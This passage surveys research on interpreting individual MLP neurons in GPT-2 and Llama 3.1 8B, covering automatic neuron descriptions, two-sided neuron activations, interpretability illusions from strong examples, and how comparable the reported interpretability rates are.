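Some neurons have a clear function that a description of what activates them would leave out. One neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium has large output weights that increase the divisor in the final normalisation step. This spreads the predicted probability more evenly across tokens but hardly changes their ranking.

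*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons through training. Their share rose from just under 5% after 100,000 steps to nearly 6% after 300,000, and most universal neurons stayed universal. Ablating them changed the model's predictions far more than ablating other neurons did, though part of this difference may be because universal neurons tend to have larger weights.

A manual survey of a single layer also left most neurons unexplained. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, *Darkness Visible* (2026) identified roles for 27 neurons and classed about 3,040 as entangled. It used only encyclopaedia text, so other kinds of text might have revealed more roles. Many of the remaining neurons may also be interpretable only in combination. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) decomposed MLP activations into groups of neurons and found that the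 same neurons contribute to several features. For specific concepts, the model adds the contributions of several groups.

### Describing every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied the method of Bills and colleagues to all 458,752 neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, for about $21,000. For each neuron, a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidate descriptions from texts that activated it strongly. A second model, the simulator, predicted the neuron's activations from each candidate, and the candidate that gave the most accurate predictions was selected. Scoring used the 20 texts in a held-out set that activated the neuron most strongly, plus five random texts.

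On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's descriptions scored 0.55. Both scores depend heavily on the simulator, which Choi and colleagues had fine-tuned on similar automatic descriptions. With a general-purpose model as the simulator, the same descriptions scored 0.38 and 0.34. The automatic descriptions scored higher with both simulators, so the ranking is much more certain than the absolute scores.

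Average scores also hide differences within and between layers. Scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, whereas in GPT-2 XL they declined steadily. In layers 14 to 18 and the last two layers, scores formed two clusters, one of well-explained neurons and one of poorly explained ones, so the average describes neither group.

### Neurons with a positive and a negative side

Choi and colleagues wrote two descriptions for each neuron because a Llama neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the residual vector h:

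activation = SiLU(w₁·h) × (w₂·h)

SiLU makes the first factor mostly positive, so the second usually determines the sign. If the first factor is 3, a second factor of 2 gives an activation of 6, and a second factor of −2 gives −6. These two values push the model's output in opposite directions. One neuron had its most negative activations on texts about the Pacific Northwest and its most positive on texts with phrases like "east coast". A single description of this neuron would have to cover both. GPT-2's neurons can only have slightly negative activations, since their nonlinearity never goes below about −0.17.

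Both sides of a neuron can relate to grammatical number. Arora and colleagues examined some neurons in their circuit for sentences like "the secretaries near the cars" by reading the texts that most activated each side. The table compares their interpretations with the automatic descriptions.

| Neuron | Side | Reading by hand | Automatic description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 17, no. 4140 | positive | plural nouns in several languages | words for qualities or categories |
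| Layer 19, no. 12056 | negative | plural subjects in English, such as "they" | direct references to objects or concepts |
| Layer 30, no. 13476 | positive | the end of English phrases like "Chen and Sandino" | specific names |
| Layer 30, no. 13476 | negative | plural nouns and verbs in other languages | a word associated with actions |

None of these automatic descriptions mentions plurals. The description of neuron 4140's negative side does mention a plural suffix, so a researcher searching the database for "plural" could find the right neuron but choose the wrong side. The descriptions are also for the instruction-tuned model, while the circuit comes from the base model, and a few neurons may have changed between the two.

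The same circuit includes a possible tense neuron, number 8563 in layer 20. According to its automatic description, its negative side responds to "will" referring to future action. Its positive side responds to phrases like "someone who", so only the negative side relates to tense. The neuron is in the circuit because it affects subject–verb agreement, and Arora and colleagues didn't test whether it controls tense.

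Some evidence suggests that separating the sides improves descriptions. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) compared four ways of combining evidence about a neuron. They chose one that describes each side separately because it did best in head-to-head comparisons.

### False meanings from strong examples

Most surveys describe a neuron using the texts that activate it most. A neuron's strongest examples might all be past-tense plot summaries in a set of film reviews, but dates in an encyclopaedia. Each search would suggest a simple but wrong meaning. In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues found this effect in BERT and called it an interpretability illusion. They attributed it partly to the narrow range of sentences in any one collection. They studied dimensions of BERT's vectors rather than MLP neurons, but searching for strong examples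 carries the same risk for both.

Choi and colleagues reduced the risk by combining web pages with chat conversations, but they still described only the strongest examples. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible.

Avrahamy and colleagues measured how such descriptions perform on weaker activations. Their own method starts from a neuron's weights, which give each token a score. It rotates the weight vector so that a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest score near the average, while a penalty keeps the result close to the original. It then hides the tokens with extreme scores and repeats the search, up to 50 times. Each rotated vector, or channel, represents one theme in the neuron's weights, and a language model combines the themes into a description.

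They compared these weight-based descriptions with those of Choi and colleagues on 150 random Llama neurons. Another language model judged which description better explained why a text activated the neuron. The weight-based descriptions had their largest advantage on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, where the judge preferred them in 63% to 69% of comparisons. Descriptions based on the strongest examples therefore seem to miss much of what a neuron does at moderate activation. Both sets describe a neuron's positive and negative sides separately, so that separation can't explain the advantage.

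The channels also suggest that many neurons combine several themes. Removing the channel that best matched a text reduced the neuron's activation on that text almost to zero, while removing a different channel left it nearly unchanged. But the researchers decide how many times to repeat the search, so the number of channels doesn't show how many themes a neuron combines.

### Precision and causal effect

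Imprecise descriptions can also score highly. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, explains in a blog post that scoring by simulation favours recall over precision because random texts rarely include near misses. For a neuron that fires on "stop" only after "don't", the description "the word stop" could score well unless the test texts included phrases like "won't stop".

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, applied a stricter test to 300 of the highest-scoring descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, checking whether each neuron fired on all texts about the described concept and on no others. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50, which gives an F1 of 0.56. A neuron with these figures would fire on 50 of 100 texts about its concept and on 28 other texts. The F1 scores correlated at only −0.1 with the original GPT-4 scores.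 All 300 descriptions had high GPT-4 scores, and such a narrow range tends to weaken any correlation, but it can't explain the low F1 scores.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons transmit the described concepts to the model's output, and found little to no causal effect. Near-duplicate neurons could explain some of these failures.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines how the scoring texts affect the scores. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, GPT-4's predictions had an average score of 0.160. For each neuron, OpenAI's data files list first the five texts that activate it most strongly. A rule that predicts an activation of 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 in the others scores 0.227 without using a description. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the texts, so it could not have followed this rule, and Chen chose the rule after looking at the data. But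 the result shows that a simulator can get a fairly good score by recognising which texts activate a neuron, without knowing which words do. For a past-tense neuron, the description "narrative prose" might be enough to get such a score.

The descriptions still contain information about their neurons. When Chen used a different model to predict the activations, the average score was 0.197 with the correct descriptions and 0.017 with descriptions swapped between neurons. Chen concludes that the level of a score reveals little about a description, but doesn't show that published rankings are wrong.

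### Which rates are comparable

| Survey | Neurons | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | all 307,200 in GPT-2 XL | score of at least 0.8 | 0.3% |
| Bills and colleagues | all 307,200 in GPT-2 XL | average score | 0.15 |
| Gurnee and colleagues | all 98,304 in GPT2-medium | recurs across seeds | 1.3% |
| *Darkness Visible* | last layer of GPT-2 Small | role identified by hand | 0.9% |
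| Choi and colleagues | 100 random in Llama 3.1 8B | average score, fine-tuned simulator | 0.61 |
| Choi and colleagues | the same 100 | average score, general simulator | 0.38 |
| Huang and colleagues | 300 best-described in GPT-2 XL | average F1 | 0.56 |

The safest comparisons are within a single study. The shares of universal neurons in GPT2-medium, GPT2-small and Pythia-160M can be compared because they use the same definition. Human and automatic descriptions of Llama neurons can also be compared if the simulator is the same. The gap between 0.61 and 0.38 measures the effect of changing the simulator.

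The rise from 0.15 in GPT-2 XL to 0.61 in Llama doesn't show that Llama's neurons are clearer, because the simulator, the texts and the number of candidate descriptions all changed, and Llama's score covers one side of a neuron at a time. The score of 0.38 is a slightly fairer comparison because its simulator used the prompting method of Bills and colleagues, but the other differences remain.

The three small percentages count different things. A neuron can recur in every model without having a simple description, and the neuron that controls certainty may be an example. A neuron with a clear meaning in one model may also be missing from another. Human raters using a looser standard judged about 35% of neurons interpretable in the ordinary models that Elhage and colleagues compared with models using softmax linear units. The TopK model's score of 0.866 is an accuracy, where chance is 0.5,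 so it can't be compared with a correlation. None of these figures is the share of neurons that track tense, number or sentiment.
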